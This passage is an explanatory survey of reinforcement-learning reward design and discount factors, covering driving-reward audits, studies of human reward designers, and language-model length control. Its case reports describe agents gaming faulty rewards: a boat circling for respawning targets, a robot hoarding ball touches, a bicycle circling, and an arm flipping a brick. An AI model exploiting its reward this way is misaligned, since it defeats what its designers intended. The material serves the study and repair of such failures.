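Tuning both the reward weights and the learning settings helped most on Humanoid. The learning settings mattered more than the weights for PPO, but the opposite was true for SAC, so a designer can't tell in advance which to tune first. The program changed γ together with the learning rate and other settings, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from γ. The best configurations had discount factors from 0.83 for Wipe to 0.999 for LunarLander. The paper's printed search range seems to exclude values below 0.98, so it probably contains an error.

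Wipe's default reward is also faulty. It rewards the robot for keeping its sponge on the table, so a robot that leaves some dirt and stays in contact until time runs out can score higher than one that finishes quickly. Policies from the joint search removed slightly more dirt than those from tuning the learning settings alone (136 against 132) but scored lower on the default reward (127 against 134).

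### The best discount factor for each task

Samiei and colleagues, whose branch example appeared in the hand calculations, tested how the layout of rewards affects which γ works best. Their agent collected 40 items, each worth 1, from two clusters on a 25 × 25 grid. It learned a table of estimated values at each of ten discount factors, with horizons from 2 steps to infinity. The best γ rose from 0.938 (a horizon of about 16 steps) when the clusters were tight to 0.969 (about 32 steps) when the items were more spread out. It also rose when there were fewer items.

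Two other tasks required longer horizons. In one, the agent had to reach a goal worth 40 among lava cells, and horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well. The other offered eight small rewards of 0.5 and a prize of 36 that disappeared after 2,116 steps, and a horizon of 128 steps worked best.

The score in all three tasks was the undiscounted total, which is what an agent with γ = 1 tries to maximise, so a perfect learner at γ = 1 could never do worse than one trained at a lower γ. In the collecting and lava tasks, however, γ = 1 was not among the best values. Discounting must have helped there by making learning easier, so the best γ might change with a different algorithm.

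Samiei and colleagues also built an agent that learns a separate set of value estimates for each of the ten discount factors and adjusts how much weight to give each set. In each of ten runs, it faced the three tasks one after another, for 4,000 episodes each. Its total reward after training stayed between 36 and 40 in every task, comparable to the best fixed discount factors. In the last task, it always collected the large prize but often missed some of the small ones. In about half of the runs, it gave most weight in that task to discount factors that had performed poorly on their own. The researchers reset the exploration rate at every switch and chose a learning rate for each task, so the agent did not have to detect or handle the changes entirely by itself.

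### More capable agents and faulty rewards

If a reward function ranks bad behaviour highest, a better learner should behave worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four environments with faulty proxy rewards and varied the agents' network size, training time, range of actions and quality of observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Sometimes true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

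This design gives better evidence about the reward function than a single poor score does, because an agent that fails to learn should score badly on both rewards. When the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, the proxy must rank some worse policies above better ones. The Mountain Car agents trained on human feedback showed the same pattern as γ rose.

Later work used the same benchmarks to test repairs. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started with a faulty proxy and learned a correction to add to it. For example, a traffic reward for high average speed can lead cars to block a motorway on-ramp. Their method uses preference labels to compare the behaviour of an agent trained on the proxy with that of a safer reference policy. Where the proxy conflicts with the labels, the method tends to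 lower the reward for the bad behaviour instead of raising the reward for the good behaviour. On every benchmark, it matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward entirely from preferences, and it needed far fewer comparisons. This suggests that a proxy can produce very bad behaviour even when only a few of its rewards are wrong.

### Bad optimum or failed learning

Most of these experiments can't show whether an agent behaved badly because the optimal policy is bad or because the agent hadn't learned that policy. For example, Wang and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on its default reward, and its average return was 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. Someone who stopped at 1,000 episodes might have blamed the reward function when the robot only needed more training.

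Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't show whether a reward function fails because its optimal policy is bad or because a good optimal policy is too hard to learn from it. On DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues combined five generated reward functions with five seeds and estimated that the choice of reward function explained 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. Both causes of failure would contribute to that 96%.

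Computing the optimal policy would distinguish between the two explanations, and some of these tasks are small enough to solve exactly. In the cleaning grid, the robot can be in 25 positions and either carries dirt or doesn't, and each of the four dirty cells has three possible conditions. That makes at most 4,050 states, or 162,000 combinations of state and time step, which backward induction could solve in seconds. The solution would show whether leaving dirt undelivered was optimal under the penalised agent's training reward or a mistake, and whether the shaping term had changed the optimal policy.

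## Audits of published reward functions and studies of their designers

Nobody can compute the optimal policy for driving through a city, but a designer can work out by hand what a few imagined drives would score and check whether the reward function ranks them sensibly. Knox and colleagues did this for published research on autonomous driving. They collected 19 papers from robotics, machine-learning and driving venues and characterised ten of them in full, mostly by writing to the researchers. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode.

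"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports with confidence that 13 of the 19 reward functions it reviewed contained shaping terms, such as a penalty for straying from the lane centre or a reward for overtaking. Such terms can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten fully characterised papers used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or argued that they left the optimal policy unchanged.

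### Crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues' main test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Everyone would rank the parked car higher. In a small example from Knox's slides, the moving car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for the crash, a total of 3. The parked car earns 0, so the reward function ranks the crash higher.

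Nine of the ten reward functions allowed a comparison between a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked, and seven of them ranked the crash higher. One of those seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress but subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km trip, the drive that crashes halfway scores 501 and the parked car scores 0.

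All nine functions rank a completed drive highest, so an agent that can drive safely still has a reason to do so. The wrong ranking matters when even the best available driving carries a serious risk of crashing, because the agent should then stay put. Also, one of the seven functions that failed was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A larger crash penalty fixes the ranking, but how large it has to be depends on γ. In the small example, a penalty of 5 reduces the crashing drive's return to −1 without discounting. At γ = 0.9 the same drive returns

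1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 − 5 × 0.656 = 0.16,

which again beats staying parked, because the penalty comes last and shrinks the most. Knox and colleagues calculated every return without discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with it.

The same kind of comparison can expose a fault in a reward that looks harmless. Suppose a car's reward is the fraction of the route it has covered. A taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

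### Kilometres per collision

The two reward functions that passed the parking test could still tolerate far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns. If p is the probability of a successful trip, the indifference point satisfies

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

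p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)].

Adding half a trip for the drive that ends in the crash, and multiplying by the length of a trip, gives kilometres per collision.

One of the two papers trained a car to cross an intersection, a trip of about 20 metres. The reward was 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. A successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. A policy therefore scores better than not moving if it makes more than about 5.1 successful crossings per crash (9.1/1.8), which is equivalent to driving more than 0.11 km per collision.

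The other paper's indifference point was 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for it, but their inputs give about −2,342, which matches the reported indifference point.) Even this stricter reward function would favour driving with a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans.

The indifference point also depends on the time limit. The researchers allowed 60 seconds at intersections with a blocked view, so the return for waiting is −3 instead of −1. If the other two returns stay the same, the indifference point falls from 0.11 km to 0.05 km per collision. Discounting at the paper's γ of 0.99 has a smaller effect, raising the original 0.11 km to 0.14 km.

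To match even the drunk teenagers' rate of roughly one collision per 2,000 km, the undiscounted penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. But some learning programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which could make the crash penalty no larger than the reward for arriving. With a huge crash penalty, an untrained agent may also learn not to drive at all, which is the right choice given how badly it drives but prevents it from practising. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using a lenient penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

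### The same discount factor at different step lengths

A discount factor applies per step, so what it means in seconds depends on how long a step lasts. Knox recommends calculating the time until a reward has shrunk to 10% of its value:

step length × log(0.1)/log(γ).

With steps of 0.1 seconds, the weight on a future reward shrinks to 10% after 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and 230 seconds at 0.999. Shrinking to 1% takes twice as long. Even at γ = 0.99, an event a minute away has almost no influence on what the agent does now.

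Most of the driving papers used γ = 0.99, but their steps ranged from a thirtieth of a second to two seconds:

| Task | Step length | γ | Time to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving with a camera | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 2.2 s |
| Racing game | 0.033 s | 0.99 | 7.6 s |
| City driving in CARLA | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 23 s |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.2 s | 0.99 | 46 s |
| Roundabout | 0.4 s | 0.99 | 92 s |
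| Choosing manoeuvres for a motion planner | about 1 s | 0.99 | 229 s |
| Deciding when to change lanes | 2 s | 0.99 | 458 s |

The same γ therefore corresponds to horizons that differ by a factor of 60.

Changing the step length without changing γ can change the optimal policy. Suppose a car can pull over now for a reward of 1 or reach its destination in 30 seconds for a reward of 10. At γ = 0.99 and 0.1-second steps, the destination is 300 steps away and worth 0.49 after discounting, so pulling over is better. With 0.2-second steps, it is 150 steps away and worth 2.2, so driving on is better. An engineer who doubles the step length has to square γ, from 0.99 to about 0.98, to keep the horizon the same in seconds.

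Rewards given on every step also need adjusting when the step length changes. A penalty of 0.1 per step is 1 per second with 0.1-second steps but 0.25 per second with 0.4-second steps, while a one-off collision penalty stays the same. The roundabout paper avoided this problem by adding up rewards every 0.1 seconds, but it applied γ only once per 0.4-second decision.

The first paper in the table shows how a short horizon can weaken the incentive to avoid crashes. Its reward function adds the car's speed in km/h at every step and subtracts 100 for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h, the penalty is less than the reward from two steps of driving. Most of the loss from a crash comes from ending the episode, which removes discounted future speed rewards of 540 at γ = 0.9 or about 5,900 at γ = 0.99.

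Suppose this car is doing 60 km/h when a stationary vehicle appears 20 metres ahead, which leaves just enough room to stop under hard braking. The vehicle moves off as soon as the car has stopped, and the car needs 8 seconds to regain its speed. At γ = 0.99, braking returns about 3,900 and crashing about 590. At γ = 0.9, both return roughly 400, and any longer wait would make crashing the better choice. On these two reward terms alone, a γ of 0.9 therefore removes nearly all of the incentive to brake. This rough calculation leaves out the paper's penalties for steering and leaving the lane, and the paper's agent also learned from human driving.

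### Hungry and thirsty

All eight driving teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from companies and universities, 22 of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward function. Eighteen had judged the result by watching a trained agent, and only two by scoring example trajectories.

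A reward function tuned this way might suit only the algorithm and settings used to tune it. To test this, Booth and colleagues used a small task called Hungry–Thirsty. Food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty. After a drink, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step.

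A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such functions with a learner that keeps a table of value estimates. They scored each function by the total number of steps the agent spent not hungry over 2,000 training episodes, so fast learning counted as well as good final behaviour.

The ranking of the reward functions at one γ was almost unrelated to their ranking at another. Booth and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. A correlation of 0.07 means that two reward functions keep the same order about 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Comparisons between four algorithms, on a smaller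 set of 107 reward functions, gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

Noise may explain part of this, because each score averaged only ten runs and the positions of food and water varied between runs. Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times and confirmed those differences, but they did not repeat the full rankings. The table shows three of the retested reward functions, with scores in thousands of steps without hunger.

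| Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2–18 | 74–89 | 91–107 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | – | 87–102 | 5–20 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 93–108 | 100–115 | 90–106 |

The reward function in the top row probably fails at γ = 0.5 because its optimal policy changes. Drinking lowers the agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.1 per step until it eats. Even in the easiest layout, the first meal comes four steps after the drink, so its reward is discounted to a sixteenth of its value. A rough calculation suggests that an agent with γ = 0.5 gets a higher return by staying thirsty.

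The poor score in the middle row looks like a failure of learning. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so adding 1 to all four rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged and gives 0, 0, 0 and 1.1. These shifted rewards favour being fed and not thirsty, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the true task. With the original rewards, however, a constant −1 per step pushes values towards −100 at γ = 0.99. If the learner's estimates start near zero, this causes the same excessive exploration as any large step cost.

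The reward function in the bottom row did well at all three discount factors. It is the true task reward multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 subtracted at every step, so it contains no hints about drinking. In the retests at γ = 0.5 and 0.8, it did at least as well as the functions that had originally ranked first there. It was less robust to a higher learning rate, at which its score fell to between 46,000 and 61,000, below the best function's 69,000 to 84,000.

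### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour each to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the four rewards, the algorithm and its settings, including γ. All the available algorithms could learn from the true task reward, but 97% of participants added shaping.

The researchers used value iteration to find the optimal policy for each participant's reward function and γ. Of the 30 submissions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 (53%) had an optimal policy that failed the task. Because these policies came from value iteration, a weak learning algorithm can't explain the failures.

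The most common cause was ranking states by how desirable they are, which about 83% of participants did at some point. One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems reasonable.

This happens because an agent that stays at the water can collect up to 0.3 on every step. If the food is nine moves away, an agent that sets out to eat often becomes thirsty on the way and then loses 1 on each step back. By a rough calculation, these trips average slightly less than 0 per step. A reward of −0.1 for being only hungry would keep the states in the same order but make waiting at the water a steady loss.

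Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function worked when the food was close and failed when it was far away, just as the loop bonus was harmless only near the goal.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) overfitted their reward function. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, an earlier attempt beat the submitted function by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes. That margin is only four steps per episode. Comparing averages across the three algorithms lowers the share to 46%. In one of the more extreme cases, a participant's rejected function scored 138,092 with one algorithm,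 while the submitted function scored 1,031.

Participants also had a reason to overfit, because the researchers offered a bonus for the best-performing agents. Each agent was trained with its designer's own algorithm and settings, so the reward function only had to work with those. The 53% figure is stronger evidence of bad design than the 68% figure, though both come from one toy task and a one-hour session.

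### Keeping the task separate from the training aids

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions, one to specify the task and one as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Researchers can then compare algorithms using the task reward, which nobody has tuned to suit any one algorithm.

Knox gives similar advice and adds that tasks with an end should have no discounting in the problem definition. He argues that people don't seem to judge outcomes by exponential discounting, and that undiscounted returns are easier to interpret. For example, if each step has a reward of -1, the return is minus the time to the goal. If a win has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the expected return is the probability of winning.

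This advice doesn't apply to endless tasks, which need either discounting or an average-reward objective, or to tasks with a real reason to discount. In other tasks, the learning algorithm can still use a lower γ, but the policy it learns may not be optimal for the undiscounted task.

Shaping is also hard to avoid when the true reward comes at the end of a long drive. Knox and colleagues accept choosing shaping terms by trial and error, because these terms are part of the solution rather than the task. They also accept changing the task's reward when an agent's behaviour reveals something the designer had not considered. They object to changing the task's reward merely because one algorithm learns better that way.

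If the program keeps shaping in a separate function, the designer can plot the true and shaped returns during training. A shaped return that rises while the true return falls is a sign of a faulty proxy. Knox points out that the true reward and shaping functions can also have different discount factors. A potential-based term keeps its guarantee in that case if the program discounts the shaping rewards separately and uses their discount factor as the γ inside the term, because the sum of the shaping rewards still telescopes.

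### Scoring a reward function against people's choices

The parking test shows only that a reward function ranks one pair of drives wrongly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Booth and Knox, 2025) extends the idea to a score over many pairs. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and a program checks whether the returns rank them the same way. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. A function that ranks 12 of 15 pairs as the person does scores 0.6.

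The score applies to a reward function and a discount factor together. With a crash penalty of 5, for example, the reward function in the small driving example matches people's judgments at γ = 1 but not at γ = 0.9. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged on infinite trajectories with the same starting conditions. On clips that stop partway, the potential of the last state could still affect the score.

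In an earlier study with 11 practitioners, access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient raised the rate at which they picked good reward functions for Hungry–Thirsty by 41%. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Everyone saw the returns of example trajectories, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and the 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which one near-perfect reward function and four failures would produce. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

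A reward function can also score highly despite having a loophole that none of the example trajectories exploits. The researchers reduced this risk by collecting clips from agents trained on different reward functions, but a stronger learner may still find behaviour that the clips don't show.

The driving audit covers papers published up to about 2020, so its counts may not describe current practice. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still finds that driving researchers give too little attention to reward design. It criticises how they combine conflicting objectives and their use of reward functions that do not change with driving conditions.

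## Case reports from simulators and games

Designers often discover a fault in a reward function only when a trained agent exploits it. Writers on reward design often cite four such cases: a boat in a racing game, a soccer robot, a simulated bicycle and a robot arm meant to stack Lego bricks. In each case, the agent earned reward for something other than the task. A different discount factor could have helped in some of these cases but not others.

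### Points that come back

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit, and it drove in a large circle timed to hit each one as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

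According to OpenAI, the boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally. Circling therefore ranks above finishing on undiscounted score, so a better learner would not have fixed the problem.

The post gives no discount factor or time limit. Whether a different γ would have kept the boat on the course depends on how fast each option earns points, which is also unknown. Suppose the course yields points at a steady rate for a 100-second race, and the lagoon yields 80% of that rate for as long as the boat stays. Racing is then better than circling only if the agent's horizon is shorter than about 62 seconds. If the lagoon yields points faster than the course, a boat already there should stay at any horizon. Even when a short horizon keeps the boat on the course, the boat is only following the targets, so it would leave if the lagoon yielded slightly more points.

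DeepMind (2020) describes the case as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. In OpenAI's account, however, the points were the game's own score, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. This affects which repairs are possible. If the agent also received a reward for finishing, the designer could delete the points or make them potential-based. If the points were the only reward, the designer would first have to add a reward for finishing, because deleting the points would leave the agent nothing to learn from and making them potential-based would make all policies equally good.

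OpenAI proposes three other remedies but reports no test of them. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish. People could rate its episodes, and OpenAI suggests that very little feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that finishing is usually the aim. OpenAI warns that an agent trained this way might learn from many racing games that leaving the road brings little penalty, and assume the same where leaving the road is dangerous.

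The designers of a soccer robot wanted it to score goals, but they also rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the accumulated rewards for touching the ball outweighed the reward for scoring. Ng and colleagues traced well-known bugs in reward shaping to terms that are not potential-based.

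The discount factor in this case is unknown, but it may not have mattered much. In the loop example, reaching the goal ended the episode and cut off all later bonuses. A soccer match continues after a goal, so a robot that shoots gives up only the touches it misses until it gets the ball back. Suppose a shot brings a reward of 1 after 20 steps, and the robot then needs another 80 steps to recover the ball. If it had kept the ball, it could have touched it every second step, 50 times in all, for a bonus of b each time. Shooting is better when

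γ²⁰ > b(1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ²).

| γ | Largest bonus per touch at which shooting is still better |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.023 |
| 0.95 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.020 |

The threshold bonus peaks at about 0.035, near γ = 0.956. With any larger bonus, the robot should keep touching the ball whatever its discount factor. A designer who values a touch at a tenth of a goal would set the bonus well above this limit.

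A potential-based version would reward the robot for gaining the ball and penalize it for losing the ball. Wiewiora (2003) notes that the robot then cannot collect a net shaping reward by going through a cycle of states.

### Progress without a charge for going back

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for heading towards the goal but no penalty for heading away. Klassen quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm remark that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

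The bicycle agent's circling was not necessarily optimal. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal and nothing for moving away. A circle of radius R is 2πR metres long, and the bicycle gets about 2R metres closer on one half of it. Circling therefore earns 1/π, or 32%, as much per metre as riding straight, but the agent can circle forever. If the goal is 1 km away, arriving brings no extra reward and rewards are not discounted, then after about 3.1 km a circling agent has collected more total reward than one that rode straight to the goal.

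With discounting, circling has the higher return only when the horizon is longer than about 2.6 km of riding. At 10 km/h and 0.01 seconds per step, this is 94,000 steps, or a γ of about 0.99999. A reward for arriving would raise the threshold. Klassen's slides do not give the discount factor of the first experiments, but few researchers use one that high.

At γ = 0.99, the horizon is only one second, or 2.8 metres of riding. Riding straight is then optimal, but the reward gives an agent facing the wrong way almost no guidance. An agent that faces directly away from the goal and turns on a 20-metre radius needs about 11 seconds before it starts to get closer. By then, discounting has reduced the reward to about 0.00001 of its value. The agent also loses nothing by continuing in the wrong direction. The original circling may therefore have been a learning failure, because the reward gave the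 agent too little reason to turn round.

Klassen's slides contain a toy version with a sharper switch. An agent moves along a row of four cells, paying 1 per move, and receives 100 for stepping from the last cell into the goal. The designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move back and a move forward together now earn −1 + 2 = 1, so without discounting the agent should go back and forth forever. With discounting, an agent in the last cell should enter the goal as long as

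100 > (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²),

which holds for γ below about 0.995. A charge of 3 for each move back makes the same round trip lose 2, so the agent has no reason to repeat it.

Martin (2003), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, reports that Randløv and Alstrøm's agent needed 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. With the resulting policies, the agent tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering roughly 7 km to reach a point 1 km away.

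Martin trained a different agent on the same task, with a penalty that grew with the bicycle's lean and with the angle between its heading and the goal. This agent fell 40 to 60 times before it could stay upright for a whole episode. After one such episode, it consistently rode directly to the goal in close to the minimum time. It chose its actions by predicting only about 1.5 seconds ahead, which was enough because the penalty for facing the wrong way applied immediately, so the agent did not have to foresee reaching the goal. Circling also brought no reward, because every moment facing away from the goal increased the penalty.

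The change of reward can't explain all of the improvement, since Martin also used a new learning algorithm and a much simpler kind of policy. Steering was a weighted sum of a few measurements, such as the lean and the angle to the goal. When Martin picked the weights at random, 0.30% of the policies consistently reached the goal, and more than half of the successful ones took a path within 1% of the best reported length. Good policies of this kind were therefore easy to find, and the earlier learning method probably contributed to the 7 km rides along with the reward.

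### A reward for the wrong condition

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a simulated arm that had to stack one Lego brick on another. To encourage lifting, the researchers rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm instead turned the brick over, which raised the bottom face without lifting the brick off the table.

The agent can exploit this fault without looping endlessly. Suppose it receives a single bonus when the brick's bottom face passes a certain height, and turning the brick over is enough to earn it. Lifting the brick earns the same bonus but is harder and takes longer. Turning it over is therefore better at every γ between 0 and 1, and the two are equal without discounting.

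If the agent instead receives a reward on every step for the height of the brick's bottom face, a longer horizon can make lifting worthwhile, because the arm can raise the brick by much more than the brick's thickness. But the agent then does best by holding the brick upside down in the air, because this raises the bottom face further. Changing γ alone does not remove this preference.

A better measure would be the height of the brick's lowest point, which rises only when the whole brick leaves the table. A designer who also rewards the finished stack could instead keep the original measure and make it potential-based. Turning the brick over would still earn some reward at first, which might slow learning, but the shaping term would not change which policy is optimal.

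### Which failures people report

A single case report can prove that a failure is possible, and if it gives the reward terms, readers can also work out how the failure happened. But case reports don't show how common such failures are, because researchers are more likely to write about a boat that circles in flames than one that finishes the race slightly late, and they have little reason to write about a reward function that worked at the first attempt.

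This selection could make faulty rewards look either more or less common than they are. Researchers are more likely to publish a spectacular failure than an ordinary one, but they probably fix most failures without publishing anything. Most practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had relied on trial and error, so many of them must have seen agents do things they did not want. To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose which reward functions to examine before they know how those functions behave. The audit of driving papers came closer to doing this.

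Retelling can also make a few incidents look like many. The CoastRunners boat appears in both OpenAI's post and DeepMind's, and teachers were still using the soccer robot in 2024, 25 years after Ng and colleagues' paper. Details can change too. In DeepMind's version, for example, the game's own score became a shaping reward. Accounts often omit the discount factor, and without it nobody can check whether the agent's behaviour was optimal for its training objective.

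### OpenAI Five

Agents trained with heavy shaping can still learn to win. OpenAI Five was a group of five neural networks that learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, mainly by playing against copies of itself. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Its reward included many terms besides winning, such as gold, experience, kills and damage to buildings. A player can collect several of these repeatedly, as the boat did with its targets.

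OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *OpenAI Five*, describes raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. The agent acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, so each step lasted about 0.13 seconds.

| γ | Time for a reward to lose half its value | 1/(1 − γ) in game time | Weight on a win 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | 0.0001 |
| 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 0.26 |

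A typical match lasts about 45 minutes. Even at the higher γ, a win that far away is discounted to 0.2% of its value, so the shaping terms must have guided most of the early play. At the lower γ, winning hardly counted until the last few minutes. Starting with a short horizon and lengthening it is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' result that the best planning horizon grows as an agent's estimates improve.

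OpenAI also made the reward zero-sum by subtracting the opposing team's average reward from each player's reward, so the teams cannot both gain from prolonging the match. Suppose both teams earn 1 per step from collecting gold. At γ = 0.9997, an endless match would be worth about 3,300 to each side without the subtraction and zero with it. A constant added to both teams' rewards also cancels out, so it does not make a longer match more attractive.

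The subtraction does not remove every reason to delay. If one team earns 1.1 per step and the other earns 1, the leading team still gains 0.1 per step, or about 330 over an endless match. It should delay winning if victory is worth less than that and it can keep its lead. In practice, the lead may be hard to keep, and the opponents are also trying to end the match.

The 2018 announcement describes a test of shaping in an earlier one-against-one version of the game. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than the shaped agent and reached a semi-professional level, below that of the best shaped agent. Shaping might make a larger difference in the full game because it is longer and has more players.

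Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training at several horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins, although the gains shrank as the horizon grew. This supports using a long horizon for an agent that already plays well, but the experiment did not test whether raising γ gradually works better than starting with a high γ.

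OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without the zero-sum adjustment, so the adjustment's contribution to the result is unknown. The victory over OG also doesn't show which policy is optimal under the shaped reward, since a perfect learner might have found that a team with a safe lead earns more reward by prolonging the match than by winning it.

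## Evidence from training language models

OpenAI Five combined many shaping terms with a discount factor below 1, but most reinforcement learning on language models uses fewer terms and no discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as an MDP. A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is the next token. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. Appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

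The main reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Designers often add terms for format, length or good intermediate steps. According to the survey, nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, and lower values remain largely unexplored. With γ = 1, a correct answer earns the same main reward whether it takes 100 tokens or 100,000, just as the undiscounted maze robot gains nothing by escaping quickly.

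Long answers cost time and money, so designers have found other ways to limit length. Yang and colleagues describe four:

- ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers over a token limit, which it tightens during training.
- DAPO applies a penalty that grows as an answer runs further past a threshold.
- LCPO states a token budget in the prompt and penalises answers that miss it.
- LEASH raises its penalty when answers are longer than a target and lowers it when they are shorter.

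### Discounting the reward for a correct answer

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used the discount factor instead. Their reward for an answer with K reasoning tokens is

γ^K × (reward for correctness) + (reward for format).

Only the correctness reward shrinks with length, and only reasoning tokens count towards K. When the discount covered the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

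Their theoretical argument uses Blackwell optimality. Let p be the probability that a policy answers correctly and L the average length of its correct answers. When γ is close to 1, the discounted correctness reward is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, a difference in p between two policies outweighs any difference in L. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever the set of policies is finite, as it is when the model always chooses its most probable token and answers have a length limit.

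The theorem doesn't cover the length of wrong answers, which earn no correctness reward however long they are. It also doesn't show that training will find a Blackwell-optimal policy. When answers are long, the approximation is accurate only if γ is very close to 1. For answers of up to 10,000 tokens, the error is at most 0.005 at γ = 0.99999, but the bound rises to 0.5 at γ = 0.9999.

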